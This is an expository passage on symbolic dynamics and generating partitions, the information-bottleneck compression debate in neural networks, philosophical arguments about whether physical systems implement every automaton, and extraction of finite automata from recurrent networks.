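A generating partition attains the system's full entropy, but trying many partitions and keeping the one with the highest estimated entropy can select a bad one, as Kennel and Buhl (2003) show in *Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data*. Suppose we divide the space into tiny boxes and give each box a random symbol. If the boxes are small enough, almost every measurement in a finite data set falls in a box of its own. The symbols then look like independent random draws, with the highest entropy any sequence could have, and contain no usable information about the system. With unlimited data the estimate would come down, because the true entropy rate of a partition cannot exceed the system's entropy. Noise also makes larger alphabets look better than they are.

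Kennel and Buhl instead check directly whether similar symbol sequences come from similar states. Their method, called symbolic false nearest neighbours, needs a series of measured states but no equations.

1. **Propose a partition.** The program places several centres in the space, each with a weight α and a fixed symbol. A state x gets the symbol of the centre z for which α/‖x − z‖² is largest. This lets a few numbers describe cells with curved borders or several separate pieces.

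2. **Turn each moment into a point on a square.** The program writes the current symbol and those before it as the digits of one fraction, and the symbols after it as the digits of another. If the sequence up to now, read backwards, is 1, 0, 1, … and the coming symbols are 1, 1, 0, …, the point is (0.101…, 0.110…) in binary. Two moments with similar recent pasts and near futures usually get points close together.

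3. **Find the nearest neighbour of each point on the square.** This identifies the other moment in the data whose symbols match best.

4. **Compare the actual states.** The program measures the distance between the two original states and ranks it against distances between randomly chosen pairs. A rank of 0.05 means that only 5 per cent of random pairs are closer.

5. **Count the false neighbours.** These are the pairs whose rank exceeds a threshold, which Kennel and Buhl set between about 0.01 and 0.3 depending on the noise. Alternatively, the program averages the worst 1 to 5 per cent of the ranks.

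6. **Adjust the partition and repeat.** A genetic algorithm, which combines and varies the better candidates, moves the centres and changes their weights to make the count as small as possible.

The tent map shows why this works. With the cut at 3/8, a moment when the state is near 0.4 and another when it is near 0.6 can have the same symbols for a long time before and after. Their points on the square are then neighbours, but the states are 0.2 apart. When states are spread evenly over the interval, 36 per cent of random pairs are closer than that, so the pair has a rank of 0.36 and counts as a false neighbour at any threshold in the recommended range. Moving the cut to 1/2 gives the two moments different symbols.

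On 2,000 points from the Ikeda map, a chaotic map of the plane, the method found a partition close to one calculated from the equations. Kennel and Buhl checked the intermediate partitions by counting how many of the map's periodic orbits had unique symbol sequences. As the number of false neighbours fell, the shortfall in topological entropy also tended towards zero, though not at every step. They then tested the Lozi map, a relative of the Hénon map with a known generating partition, and the estimated cut was still close to the correct one after they added 10 per cent noise to the data. For heat measurements from a combustion engine, there was no known correct partition to compare against, but a three-symbol partition produced far fewer large errors than dividing the readings into bins with equal numbers of readings.

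The method in effect searches for the partition that does best on the reconstruction test, using both past and future symbols. However, their preprint of the same title (2002) notes that with limited or noisy data, the partition that best locates the present state may differ from the one that best predicts a future state. It calls generating partitions "irrelevant entirely" if the aim is to predict one measured variable from another. So the partition that best locates the activation vector may be the wrong one for an investigator who wants symbols that predict a network's output.

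### Higher dimensions and non-hyperbolic systems

More recent methods look for the folds themselves. In the tent map, the fold appears at the value 1, and the correct cut is at 1/2, the state that the map sends to 1. Chai and Lan (2021), in *Symbolic partition in chaotic maps*, extend this idea to curves in two and three dimensions. They start with a curve along which states spread apart, apply the map and look for sharp bends. If a bend is hard to place, they apply the map a few more times to sharpen it, then trace the sharpest point back to find the bend's position. They cut through the states that the map sends to the bends.

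Chai and Lan processed 180 pieces of curve to partition a version of the Hénon map with weak folding, where earlier researchers had disagreed about the correct partition. They checked the result by comparing its entropy rate with the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate, which should equal the system's entropy here. Both were about 0.263 in natural-logarithm units, or 0.38 bits per step. A three-dimensional map with 250 pieces of curve also passed the check. But the exclusive-or partition would pass too, since it has full entropy without being generating, so the check can rule out many wrong partitions but cannot confirm the right one. The method also assumes that states spread apart in only one direction, and Chai and Lan say that extending it to several directions is key for real applications.

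Li, Guo and Lan (2025), in *The symbolic partition with generalized Koopman analysis*, locate folds without following curves. They divide the space into boxes and record in a matrix which boxes the map sends to which. For the tent map and four equal boxes, the matrix is

| From | to box 1 | to box 2 | to box 3 | to box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| box 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| box 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
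| box 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| box 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If we put +1 in box 2 and −1 in box 3, the next step spreads both over boxes 3 and 4, where they cancel. In matrix terms, [0, 1, −1, 0] is a left eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. The cancellation shows that the map lays these two neighbouring boxes on top of each other, so a fold must lie within them, between 1/4 and 3/4. Repeating the analysis with smaller boxes in that region locates the fold more precisely.

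For the standard Hénon map, Li and colleagues located one point of the boundary at x = 0.704 ± 0.003, compared with 0.703 in earlier work. Adding a little noise widened the uncertainty to ± 0.020 and limited how precisely they could place the boundary. They also partitioned a three-dimensional hyperchaotic map, in which states spread apart in more than one direction.

The latest extension covers systems that move continuously in time, such as the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection. An investigator must first convert the continuous motion into steps by recording where it crosses a chosen surface, and a poorly chosen surface misses part of the motion. Li and Lan (2026), in *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns*, choose the surface from the rise and fall of the measurements and then search for folds. For the Chen system, one of their examples, the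 number of symbols depended on a judgement about missing data. The recorded points were slightly asymmetric and seemed to require eight symbols, but Li and Lan argue that a longer run would be symmetric and four symbols are therefore enough.

Li and Lan also state that mathematicians have proved the existence of generating partitions only for hyperbolic systems, and that the question is open for non-hyperbolic and high-dimensional ones. This is compatible with Krieger's theorem, which covers a far larger class of systems but allows exceptions of measure zero. Li and Lan want a one-to-one match between runs and permitted sequences, with no exceptions.

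All these examples have two or three dimensions, so they offer little direct help with a large network. For each centre, Kennel and Buhl's program must adjust one more value than there are dimensions. With eight symbols and ten centres per symbol, that makes 240 values in two dimensions and 327,760 in the 4,096 dimensions of the smallest Llama 3 model's vectors. The fold-finding methods have a further problem, because a transformer's layers do not apply the same map repeatedly.

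### The dispute over compression in neural networks

In neural network research, the dispute was over how much information a layer carries about the network's input. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks to classify 4,096 equally likely inputs. They divided each unit's output range into bins, treated the combination of bins a layer's units fell into as that layer's symbol, and tracked the mutual information between symbols and inputs. Early in training, the layers gained information about the correct answer. Later, the measured information about the input fell. They called this second phase compression, attributed it to the randomness of the training procedure, and proposed that it explains why trained networks do well on new inputs.

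In a network without internal randomness, however, the input X fully determines the activation vector T, so there is no uncertainty about T once X is known. The mutual information is therefore just the entropy of T:

I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X) = H(T).

If all 4,096 inputs produce different vectors, each vector has probability 1/4,096 and H(T) = log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. H(T) stays at 12 bits before, during and after training, however close the vectors are, as long as no two are identical.

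A binned measurement replaces T with a cell label B and computes H(B), which depends on how the inputs are distributed over the cells. If 4,096 inputs are spread evenly over 64 cells, H(B) is 6 bits. If training gathers them into two tight groups of 2,048, each within its own cell, H(B) is 1 bit. The other 11 bits needed to identify an input are still in the vectors, in differences smaller than a cell.

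Even a single unit can appear to compress its input. Suppose its output is tanh(wx), which rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, and the 4,096 inputs x are evenly spaced between −1 and 1. We divide the output range into 20 bins of width 0.1. With w = 1, the outputs lie between about −0.76 and 0.76 and occupy 16 bins, and H(B) is about 4.0 bits. If training increases w to 10, about 85 per cent of the outputs fall in the two end bins, and H(B) drops to about 2.0 bits. Yet tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so in both cases the output still carries all 12 bits of information about the input.

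The crowding at the ends is called saturation, and *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) identified it as a source of the reported compression. Networks with tanh units showed compression, but networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and do not flatten for positive ones, generally did not. Compression also appeared in networks trained without random sampling of the data, which counts against randomness as its cause. It did not seem necessary for doing well on new inputs, since some networks did so without compressing.

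Goldfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the binned curves had been measuring how tightly the vectors cluster, rather than information. In a deterministic network with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, the true information is either constant or, for continuous inputs, infinite, so it cannot fall gradually during training. To get a quantity that can change, they added a little random noise to the output of every unit. The noise makes inputs with nearby vectors hard to tell apart, so the information falls as vectors draw together. They found that it fell when inputs of the same class formed tight clusters. Binned measurements also fall when this happens, because vectors in a tight cluster tend to share a cell.

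On this account, the problem resembles the displaced cut in the tent map, except that Bollt and colleagues moved the cut, whereas training moves the activations and leaves the bins fixed. In both cases, the entropy of the symbols can change because the boundaries have shifted relative to the states. Using the same bins is therefore not enough to make two stages of training comparable, since bins that separate the activations well at the start may separate them badly at the end.

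*Information Bottleneck: Exact Analysis of (Quantized) Neural Networks* (Lorenzen et al., 2022) avoids choosing bins by studying networks that round their own activations to a limited set of values. Each rounded vector is a cell that the computation itself uses. If two inputs produce the same rounded vector, every later layer responds identically to both, so the information lost is real and can be calculated exactly. The output layer compressed in all the paper's experiments, but whether the hidden layers did depended on the activation function. The paper also confirms that, in ordinary networks, different ways of binning can lead to opposite conclusions. So the original curves were not all artefacts, but the critics were right that hidden-layer compression is not a general feature of training.

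For today's language models, the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues settles the question for exact arithmetic. If we pick one of 4,096 different prompts at random, then with probability one the last vector carries all 12 bits of information about which prompt it was, both before training and after any finite number of training steps. If a coarse measurement gave 5 bits at some stage, that would be evidence of how the vectors cluster at the scale of the measurement's cells, and the figure means little without that scale.

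The theorem doesn't cover whether clustering helps a network handle new inputs, which was the more interesting half of the original claim. It also doesn't cover information lost through rounding. In the tanh example with w = 10, all 4,096 outputs are different in 64-bit arithmetic. In a 32-bit format, the outputs for the roughly 200 inputs above about 0.9 all round to exactly 1, so those inputs can no longer be told apart from the unit's output.

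## Is there one correct symbolic description, or many?

Most systems have many correct symbolic descriptions, even if we accept only those that lose no information. These descriptions can attribute different numbers of states, amounts of memory and even kinds of computation to the same system. But once an investigator has decided what to measure, the system's behaviour determines the smallest machine that predicts the measurements. How to decide what to measure is harder to settle. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle drew the most radical conclusion, that almost any physical object counts as running any program.

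### One map, many predictive machines

The doubling map, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, has infinitely many generating partitions. We can compare them by how much someone would have to remember about past symbols to predict future ones as well as possible. Pasts that lead to the same predictions can be grouped together, since there is no need to remember which of them occurred. These groups are the states of the minimal predictive machine. The entropy of its current state is the amount of information it has to store, in bits.

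*Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (Kolen and Pollack, 1993) describes how the physicists Crutchfield and Young used such machines to judge the complexity of physical systems. A constant sequence and a completely random one each need only one state, because the past doesn't help to predict what comes next in either. A sequence that repeats every five steps needs five states.

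If we cut the doubling map's interval at 1/2 and choose the starting point at random, the symbols behave like fair coin tosses, so the machine has one state and stores nothing. If we instead cut the interval into quarters labelled A, B, C and D, each symbol gives the first two binary digits of the number (00, 01, 10 and 11 respectively). Doubling removes the first digit, so the second digit of one symbol becomes the first digit of the next. A and C are therefore followed by A or B, while B and D are followed by C or D. The machine needs one state for each of these two cases, and the states are equally likely, so it stores 1 bit.

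| Cuts at | States of the minimal predictive machine | Entropy rate (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 2 | 1 |
| all multiples of 1/8 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 1/√2 | infinitely many | 1 |

In the last two rows, the past symbols confine the current state to an interval, and each interval gives different predictions. Each end of the interval is 0, 1 or a point on the run that starts from the second cut. With that cut at 0.7, the run goes to 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and back to 0.4, so only a few ends are possible, and ten different intervals occur. With the cut at 1/√2 (about 0.707), the run never repeats, because 1/√2 is irrational, and new intervals keep appearing.

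All five partitions are generating and give the full entropy of 1 bit per step. The entropy is a property of the map, but the number of states and the stored information depend on the partition.

### Markov partitions that do not translate

The halves and the quarters are easy to translate into each other. We turn the binary string 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 into the quarters B, C, A, B by reading each digit together with the next, and we go back by keeping the first digit of each pair. Teramoto and Komatsuzaki (2010) show in *How does a choice of Markov partition affect the resultant symbolic dynamics?* that some Markov partitions of the same map do not translate into each other this way.

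Their example is the roof map, whose graph rises in a straight line and then falls. In one version, a number x up to 0.4 goes to 1.5x + 0.4, and any larger x goes to (1 − x)/0.6. If we cut at 0.4 and call the left cell L and the right cell R, then L is always followed by R, while R can be followed by either. The map sends 0.625 to itself, so its sequence is RRRR….

Teramoto and Komatsuzaki then add a cut at this resting state, which splits R into M, from 0.4 to 0.625, and N, from 0.625 to 1. The new partition is also Markov and has the same topological entropy, about 0.694 bits per step. But M is always followed by N, and N only by L or M, so no symbol can follow itself and the transition graph allows no constant sequence. Someone who had only the graph would conclude that the system has no resting state.

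To translate an R into M or N, we have to count how many R's remain before the next L. The last R before an L must be an N, the one before that an M, and so on, alternating. A run of R's can be arbitrarily long, so there is no limit to how far ahead we may have to look, and the infinite sequence RRRR… has no L to count back from.

Teramoto and Komatsuzaki prove that translation is possible in both directions, without reference to the infinite past or future, if the finer partition keeps the coarser one's borders and the map carries every border of the finer partition onto a border of the coarser one. The quarters meet this condition because doubling carries 1/4 to 1/2 and 3/4 to 3/2, which also becomes 1/2. The extra border at 0.625 doesn't meet it, because it goes to itself and not to a border of the first partition.

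### The rotating point

Kolen and Pollack found that the choice of cells can also change the kind of computation a system appears to perform. Linguists and computer scientists rank languages (sets of permitted strings) by the machine needed to recognise them. A finite automaton can recognise any regular language. A context-free language may also require a stack, a memory that gives access only to the most recently added item. A context-sensitive language may require a memory that the machine can search more freely.

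A finite automaton can't recognise the language of all strings with some number of r's followed by the same number of l's, because it can't count past a fixed number. A machine with a stack can recognise it by adding an item for each r and removing one for each l. One stack isn't enough if an equal number of a third letter has to follow, because matching the l's has already emptied it.

Kolen and Pollack imagine watching a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals, the observer writes r if the dot is in the right half and l if it is in the left. Each run of r's, together with the run of l's after it, counts as a sentence. If the wheel makes 0.15 of a turn between observations and starts at the edge of the right half, the observer writes

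rrrrlll rrrllll rrrlll

and then the same 20 letters again. Any fixed speed gives at most three different sentences, in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by no more than one. When Kolen and Pollack pooled the sentences from wheels of different speeds, the resulting language was context-free. They then divided the circle into three regions, r, c and l. Each speed now gave up to seven sentences with three nearly equal runs, and the pooled language was context-sensitive.

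A single system can give the same result if its speed changes. Kolen and Pollack simulated a rotating point whose speed drifted slowly, controlled by a chaotic subsystem. With two regions, the lengths of successive runs again matched those of a context-free language, and with three, they matched those of a context-sensitive language.

Kolen and Pollack illustrate what they call the observers' paradox with a dot on a turning wheel. An observer divides the wheel into equal regions and records a symbol for the region the dot is in. The symbols come in runs of nearly equal length because the dot sweeps out equal angles in equal times. Nothing in the wheel works as a stack, the kind of memory a machine could use to match the lengths of the runs. Kolen and Pollack reject the reply that the speed and angle together form a stack, since a stack must allow a machine to add and remove symbols freely.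 They conclude that computational complexity can't be an intrinsic property of a physical system, as mass is, because it arises from the system and the observer's measurements together.

### How much of the complexity comes from the observer?

The language classes in the example above describe an idealised collection of wheels, and no finite record could establish them. A wheel at one speed produces a few sentences, and any finite set of sentences is a regular language. An automaton with 20 states reproduces the example's entire stream. The context-free language appears only when we pool wheels with no lower limit on their speed, so that runs can be arbitrarily long. A drifting wheel with a minimum speed would have a longest possible run, and its sentences would form a regular language whether we used two regions or three.

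The description also depends on how the stream is divided into sentences. Kolen and Pollack point out that the two-region stream becomes context-sensitive if each sentence consists of three runs instead of two. They raise a similar objection to Crutchfield and Young, whose assumption that every part of a permitted string is also permitted influenced which languages they found.

So the language class depends on how the wheel moves and on the observer's choice of regions, sentence breaks and range of speeds. Once those choices are fixed, the wheel's motion determines the letters. Some quantities don't depend on the observer. A wheel turning at constant speed has an entropy of 0 under every finite partition, so redrawing the regions can't make it produce new information at every step. The doubling map does produce new information at every step, with an entropy of 1 bit under every generating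 partition.

### Does a rock run every program?

Putnam's argument goes further because it lets the observer choose the cells after the system has run. He makes it in *Representation and Reality* (1988), and Chalmers goes through it step by step in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Putnam's target is functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to run the right program. If a rock runs every program, functionalism implies that the rock has a mind.

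Putnam considers an object such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Signals from outside constantly affect the rock, so he assumes that its exact physical state never repeats. We can then let A stand for all the rock's states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B for all its states during the other three. Under this mapping, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton without input, since we only need to list its states in order and assign the minutes to match. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

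Some critics object that cells assembled in this way are unnatural, but Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support this objection. (Krieger's theorem also allows cells of almost any shape.) Chalmers instead objects that an automaton's rules cover every state it could be in, whereas Putnam's mapping reproduces a single run. With slightly different weather at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state that belongs to neither A nor B. And if the automaton also has a rule that C leads to D, some state of the rock has to correspond to C, and that state would have to lead to one that corresponds to D. Putnam's mapping assigns nothing to C, because C didn't occur in that run.

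Chalmers therefore requires the mapping to cover every state of the automaton, including those the system did not enter. Each transition must hold regardless of how the system reached the state.

Chalmers then shows that this isn't enough for automata without input. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that reliably passes through a fixed series of states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we match the clock's states to the automaton's run from its starting state. With each further dial setting, we match them to a run from a state we haven't covered yet, until we have covered them all. Every transition now holds reliably, so the object implements the automaton. Since most objects contain a dial and many contain a clock, Chalmers concedes that Putnam's result holds in a slightly weaker form. He blames the choice of automata. Without input, each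 state has only one possible successor, and that structure is far too simple for a mind.

The problem remains when a system takes input, which allows a state to have several successors. Suppose a system records all its inputs, so that every input history leads to a different physical state. We can then take any automaton with the same input–output behaviour and label each physical state with the state that automaton would have reached after the same inputs. With a dial added to cover any remaining states, the system implements that automaton. By this standard, a device that records its inputs and always outputs 0 also runs a program that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. The problem also applies to trained networks, since a language model maps different prompts to different vectors.

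To solve this problem, Chalmers divides the automaton's state into components, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Each component must correspond to a separate physical region, and the regions must affect one another as the rules for the components require. He argues that very few physical systems have the right structure to implement a complicated automaton.

Bishop (2002) replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* by defending a weaker form of Putnam's claim. He argues that over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton, which is the series of states the automaton goes through as it executes a program. Whether a trace could be enough for a mind is a question about consciousness, which a symbolic description of a network does not have to settle. We want such a description to predict what the network will do with new inputs, and a mapping that covers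 only a recorded run cannot do that.

Even under Chalmers' full conditions, a network can have several correct descriptions, because it can implement several automata at once. Imagine a recurrent network that counts its input tokens from 0 to 5 and then starts again at 0. Recording only whether the count is odd or even gives an automaton with two states, while recording the remainder after dividing the count by 3 gives one with three. Both automata have correct rules for every state and every input, and neither is a simplified version of the other. The philosopher Oron Shagrir examines whether rival theories of implementation can avoid such cases, and argues that implementing several automata at once undermines the idea that running the right automaton is sufficient for having a mind.

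### Minimality and stability as selection rules

The minimal predictive machine selects one description for a given measurement. *Complementarity in classical dynamical systems* (beim Graben and Atmanspacher, 2006) describes a version of this approach by Shalizi and Moore. The investigator chooses the first partition, and the system's behaviour determines how to refine or merge the partition's cells. The investigator still has to choose the question, but the result is objective after that.

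We can't make that choice by preferring the smallest machine either, because the best measurement would then be a label that never changes. If we allow only generating partitions, cutting the doubling map at 1/2 gives a one-state machine, but it isn't the only good candidate.

One of them gives the symbol 1 to all numbers from 3/8 to 7/8 and the symbol 0 to the rest. The symbol is then the first binary digit of x, flipped if the next two digits are both 1. The first digit of a random number is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the later digits are, so these symbols also behave like fair coin tosses and need only one state. They also lose no information, apart from exceptions of measure zero. Wherever the symbols 0100 occur, the binary digit at the start must be 0, whatever comes later, and we can then work out all the earlier digits one by one. In a typical sequence 0100 keeps recurring,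 so we can recover every digit. So at least two lossless two-cell partitions have the smallest possible machine, and their borders are in different places.

*Contextual Emergence of Mental States from Neurodynamics* (Atmanspacher and beim Graben, 2007) argues that a description of neurons alone doesn't determine which groups of brain states count as mental states. The psychologist has to supply the candidates, such as wakefulness and sleep, and the grouping is acceptable only if it is stable as the brain's activity changes.

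To apply the rule, they record the possible transitions between cells in a matrix T, with a 1 where a transition is possible and a 0 where it is not. The grouping passes in either of two cases. In one case, some power of T has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, which means that every cell returns to itself after a fixed number of steps. With suitable time steps, wakefulness and sleep alternate, so

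T = [0 1; 1 0] and T² = [1 0; 0 1].

In the other case, some power of T has only positive entries, so the system can go from any cell to any cell in the same number of steps. Atmanspacher and beim Graben expect this of a finer division into many mental states with different contents. They add that instability would be a very strong argument against a set of cognitive states, even one that had seemed empirically plausible.

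The rule excludes some bad partitions. Putnam's cells alternate like wakefulness and sleep during the recorded seven minutes, but Atmanspacher and beim Graben also require the pattern to survive small disturbances, which his construction doesn't ensure. However, many partitions pass, including both the halves and the quarters of the doubling map and both descriptions of the counting network. In the ticking network from the beginning, the variable x causes the output, and y only changes sign along with it. Dividing the network's states by x or by y gives two alternating cells, so the rule doesn't show which variable causes the output.

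### Incompatible partitions

If several partitions pass, we can compare them as beim Graben and Atmanspacher do, by asking what two observers could learn if each used a different partition and had unlimited past and future symbols. The partitions are compatible if both observers could distinguish exactly the same sets of states, ignoring sets of measure zero, and incompatible otherwise. In the extreme case, called complementarity, the only set the observers have in common is the entire space.

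Their example is a square in which nothing moves. One observer records whether a point is in the left or right half, and the other records whether it is in the upper or lower half. Neither can learn what the other knows, however long they watch, so the two partitions are complementary. The odd–even and remainder descriptions of the counting network are complementary in the same way.

The term comes from quantum mechanics, where some pairs of quantities can't both have exact values. Here a state can have both. A count that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 must be 5, so the two incomplete descriptions together identify the state exactly. Blutner and beim Graben (2014), in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, apply the idea to recordings of brain activity and note that coarse measurements such as electroencephalography can make a non-quantum neural network appear to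 have incompatible properties.

Generating partitions are always compatible, because each of them eventually distinguishes every state. Atmanspacher and beim Graben suggest that this could help explain why psychology has no unified theory. A partition that researchers choose ad hoc is unlikely to be generating, so models built on such partitions are probably incompatible with one another. But they overstate when they write that a non-generating partition has no well-defined mapping to any other. For example, anyone who knows the exact count from 0 to 5 can tell whether it is odd. That translation is well defined, though it works in only one direction, and useful coarse descriptions are often related to finer ones in this way.

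A later paper, *Complementary Observables and Non-Boolean Logic Outside Quantum Physics* (2015), goes further and calls two partitions compatible only if both are generating. Taken literally, this definition makes every non-generating partition incompatible with itself. The paper also claims that the cells of non-generating partitions are unstable, but wakefulness and sleep met the stability rule without forming a generating partition.

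Compatible descriptions can also disagree about important details. Both partitions of the roof map are generating, because the map stretches each cell by a factor of at least 1.5. Beim Graben and Atmanspacher define compatibility for invertible maps, but if we extend their definition to the roof map, the two partitions are compatible. Yet one has a constant sequence for the resting state and the other has none. This difference doesn't affect compatibility because a single state has measure zero, but it can matter in a network that computes by settling into a resting state, since that state may be the answer.

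### Symbols and continuous minds

Cognitive scientists have long disagreed about whether thought consists of discrete symbols or continuous change. Spivey and Dale favour continuity and describe mental activity as patterns of neural activation that are always partly consistent with several mental states. In *Continuous Dynamics in Real-Time Cognition* (2006), they picture this activity as a path through a space of possible brain states. The path visits attractor basins, which are regions that draw activity towards a recognised word or object, but it also passes through the states between them.

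In *From apples and oranges to symbolic dynamics* (2005), Dale and Spivey proposed symbolic dynamics as a framework for reconciling different notions of representation. The system follows a continuous path through its state space, and the symbols label the regions it passes through. If the partition into regions is generating, the path and the complete sequence of symbols contain the same information, so neither description has to be an approximation of the other.

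The two accounts can still differ at any one moment. If a listener's brain activity is halfway between the basins for two similar words, a partition still has to assign that state to one cell. The current symbol therefore can't show the ambiguity, although later symbols may reveal it. A finer partition could include a separate cell for ambiguous states, but it would still have to assign states near that cell's borders to one side or the other.

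The framework also leaves open which symbols a psychologist should use, because the cells of a generating partition need not match any word, object or category that a person would recognise. So even if the brain's activity had a lossless symbolic description, that alone would not be evidence that people think in symbols. Such evidence would have to show that something in the brain responds the same way to all states within a cell of the partition, and differently when activity crosses into another cell.

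## What is recovered when a finite automaton is extracted from a recurrent network?

Extraction usually recovers a small automaton that gives the same answers as the network on most inputs. This agreement doesn't show that the network's own activity moves between the automaton's states, though early methods assumed that it does. Recurrent networks are the natural place to look for automata because, like automata, they apply one update rule to each input symbol in turn. The investigator only has to decide which activation vectors count as the same state.

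### From vectors to a machine

Researchers mostly tested extraction on networks that had learned a regular language, a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise. One example is the set of strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. An automaton for it needs four states. Three record whether the string so far ends in zero, one or two 0s, and the fourth records that 000 has occurred. The network reads example strings one symbol at a time and learns to give a high output after a permitted string and a low one after a forbidden string.

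Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted automata in four steps.

1. **Run the network.** The program starts from the network's initial vector and tries every possible first symbol, then every possible second symbol, and so on.

2. **Group the vectors.** It divides the output range of each unit into q equal intervals. With N units this makes qᴺ cells, and each cell that a vector reaches becomes a state of the automaton.

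3. **Record the transitions.** For each cell and each symbol, the program notes which cell comes next. If several vectors reach the same cell, it follows only the first. It stops when no new cells turn up.

4. **Minimise the machine.** A standard algorithm merges states that no further input could tell apart.

In Omlin and Giles's worked example, a network with two units and three intervals per unit has nine cells. The search reaches six of them, and minimisation reduces the six states to the four described above.

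The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units in the network. With 50 units and three intervals per unit, there are 3⁵⁰ cells, or about 7 × 10²³. Omlin and Giles's experimental networks had only eight units, which gives 6,561 cells at three intervals per unit. The search also visits only the cells that vectors reach.

The third step assumes that all vectors in a cell lead to the same next cell. The program never checks this, because it follows only one vector per cell. Before minimisation, the automaton therefore behaves exactly like a copy of the network in which, after every symbol, we replace the current vector with the first vector that reached its cell. Comparing the automaton's answers with the network's is thus a replacement test at every step.

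### Why the automaton can outperform the network

Omlin and Giles generated a random ten-state automaton, labelled strings with it and trained 25 networks on each of five training sets. They extracted automata from every network, using values of q from 2 to 10. Different values of q often gave different machines, and several of these classified the whole training set correctly. Omlin and Giles call such machines consistent and recommend choosing the smallest. For the networks trained on 1,000 strings, the average error rates in per cent were as follows:

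| Test strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of up to 15 symbols | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 random strings of 100 symbols | 4.61 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols | 4.59 | 0.02 | 4.41 |

The smallest automaton made far fewer errors on the language than the network it came from. A likely reason is that replacing each vector with a fixed one stops small deviations from building up over a long string. On the longest strings, the network was wrong 4.59 per cent of the time and the automaton 0.02 per cent, so the two must have disagreed on at least about 4.5 per cent of them. The automaton therefore fails the replacement test on those strings as a description of the network, and it is almost no help in working out when the network makes mistakes.

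The rule for choosing among automata has the same bias. It compares them with the training labels, so it favours automata that match the language over those that match the network. A training set of 50 strings was too small for either the networks or the automata to do well. The networks misclassified about 58 per cent of the short test strings, and the smallest consistent automata extracted from them misclassified about 40 per cent.

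### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that grouping vectors can produce a machine that the network's dynamics do not support. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Similar vectors do not guarantee this. In a chaotic network, nearby vectors move apart, so even a tiny region of the state space can contain vectors that lead to different outputs.

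Kolen's example is a network of three units that receives no input and outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. The points were still close together after one step. They first fell on both sides of the boundary between A and B at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region where the network's activity stays. An observer who treated the initial ball as one state would see it lead sometimes to A and sometimes to B, although the network is deterministic.

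The grid method would hide this. Suppose we apply it to the doubling map with a cut at 1/2, starting from 0.3 in the left cell. The first step goes to 0.6 in the right cell, and the second goes to 0.2 in the left cell. The program has already visited that cell, so it stops and returns a machine that produces 0, 1, 0, 1, .... The actual run gives 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, .... The machine is deterministic, but its fourth symbol is wrong. A finer grid can postpone the error, but for most starting points it can't remove it, because a finite automaton without input must eventually repeat itself and the binary digits of an irrational number never settle into a repeating pattern.

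(Kolen's other objection is the observers' paradox, which he and Pollack illustrated with the turning wheel.)

Kolen's network shows that extraction can fail, but he built it for that purpose, and it had not learned a language. Omlin and Giles plotted vectors from a trained network and found that they formed clusters. They report that these clusters tend to be well separated in networks that have learned their language well. Kolen also accepts extraction as a way to design automata when the engineer discards the network afterwards. The low error rates of the smallest automata support that use.

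### What noise rules out

*The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (Casey, 1996) offers a theory of when a recurrent network contains an automaton that can be extracted. The theory covers networks that run an automaton correctly even when noise disturbs their vectors. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a section of an online book about recurrent networks, the main theorem is that the vectors of such a network must lie in separate closed regions, one for each state of the automaton, and that each region must have some thickness in every direction.

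The book also gives an exact condition for a network to behave as an automaton. Whenever the automaton goes from state j to state i on symbol k, the network must satisfy

fₖ(Xⱼ) ⊆ Xᵢ,

where Xⱼ is the region for state j and fₖ is the network's update on symbol k. Every vector in a region must land in the same next region, which is a strict form of the closure test, with the input supplied. The regions need not cover the whole space, so they form a partition only if we add a cell for everything left over.

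A counting argument shows why noise has this effect. Suppose each of d units has an output between −1 and 1, and noise can shift each output to any value within ε of where it would have been. Take two input strings that need different answers after some common continuation. No vector can be reachable after both, because the network could then give the same answer for both strings, and one would be wrong. The vectors reachable after each string fill at least a box with sides of length ε. Boxes for different automaton states can't overlap, so there can be at most (2/ε)ᵈ states. With two units and ε = 0.1, that is 400. Kolen's ball could not be a state of such a network, because noise would move the vector between points with different futures and make some answers wrong.

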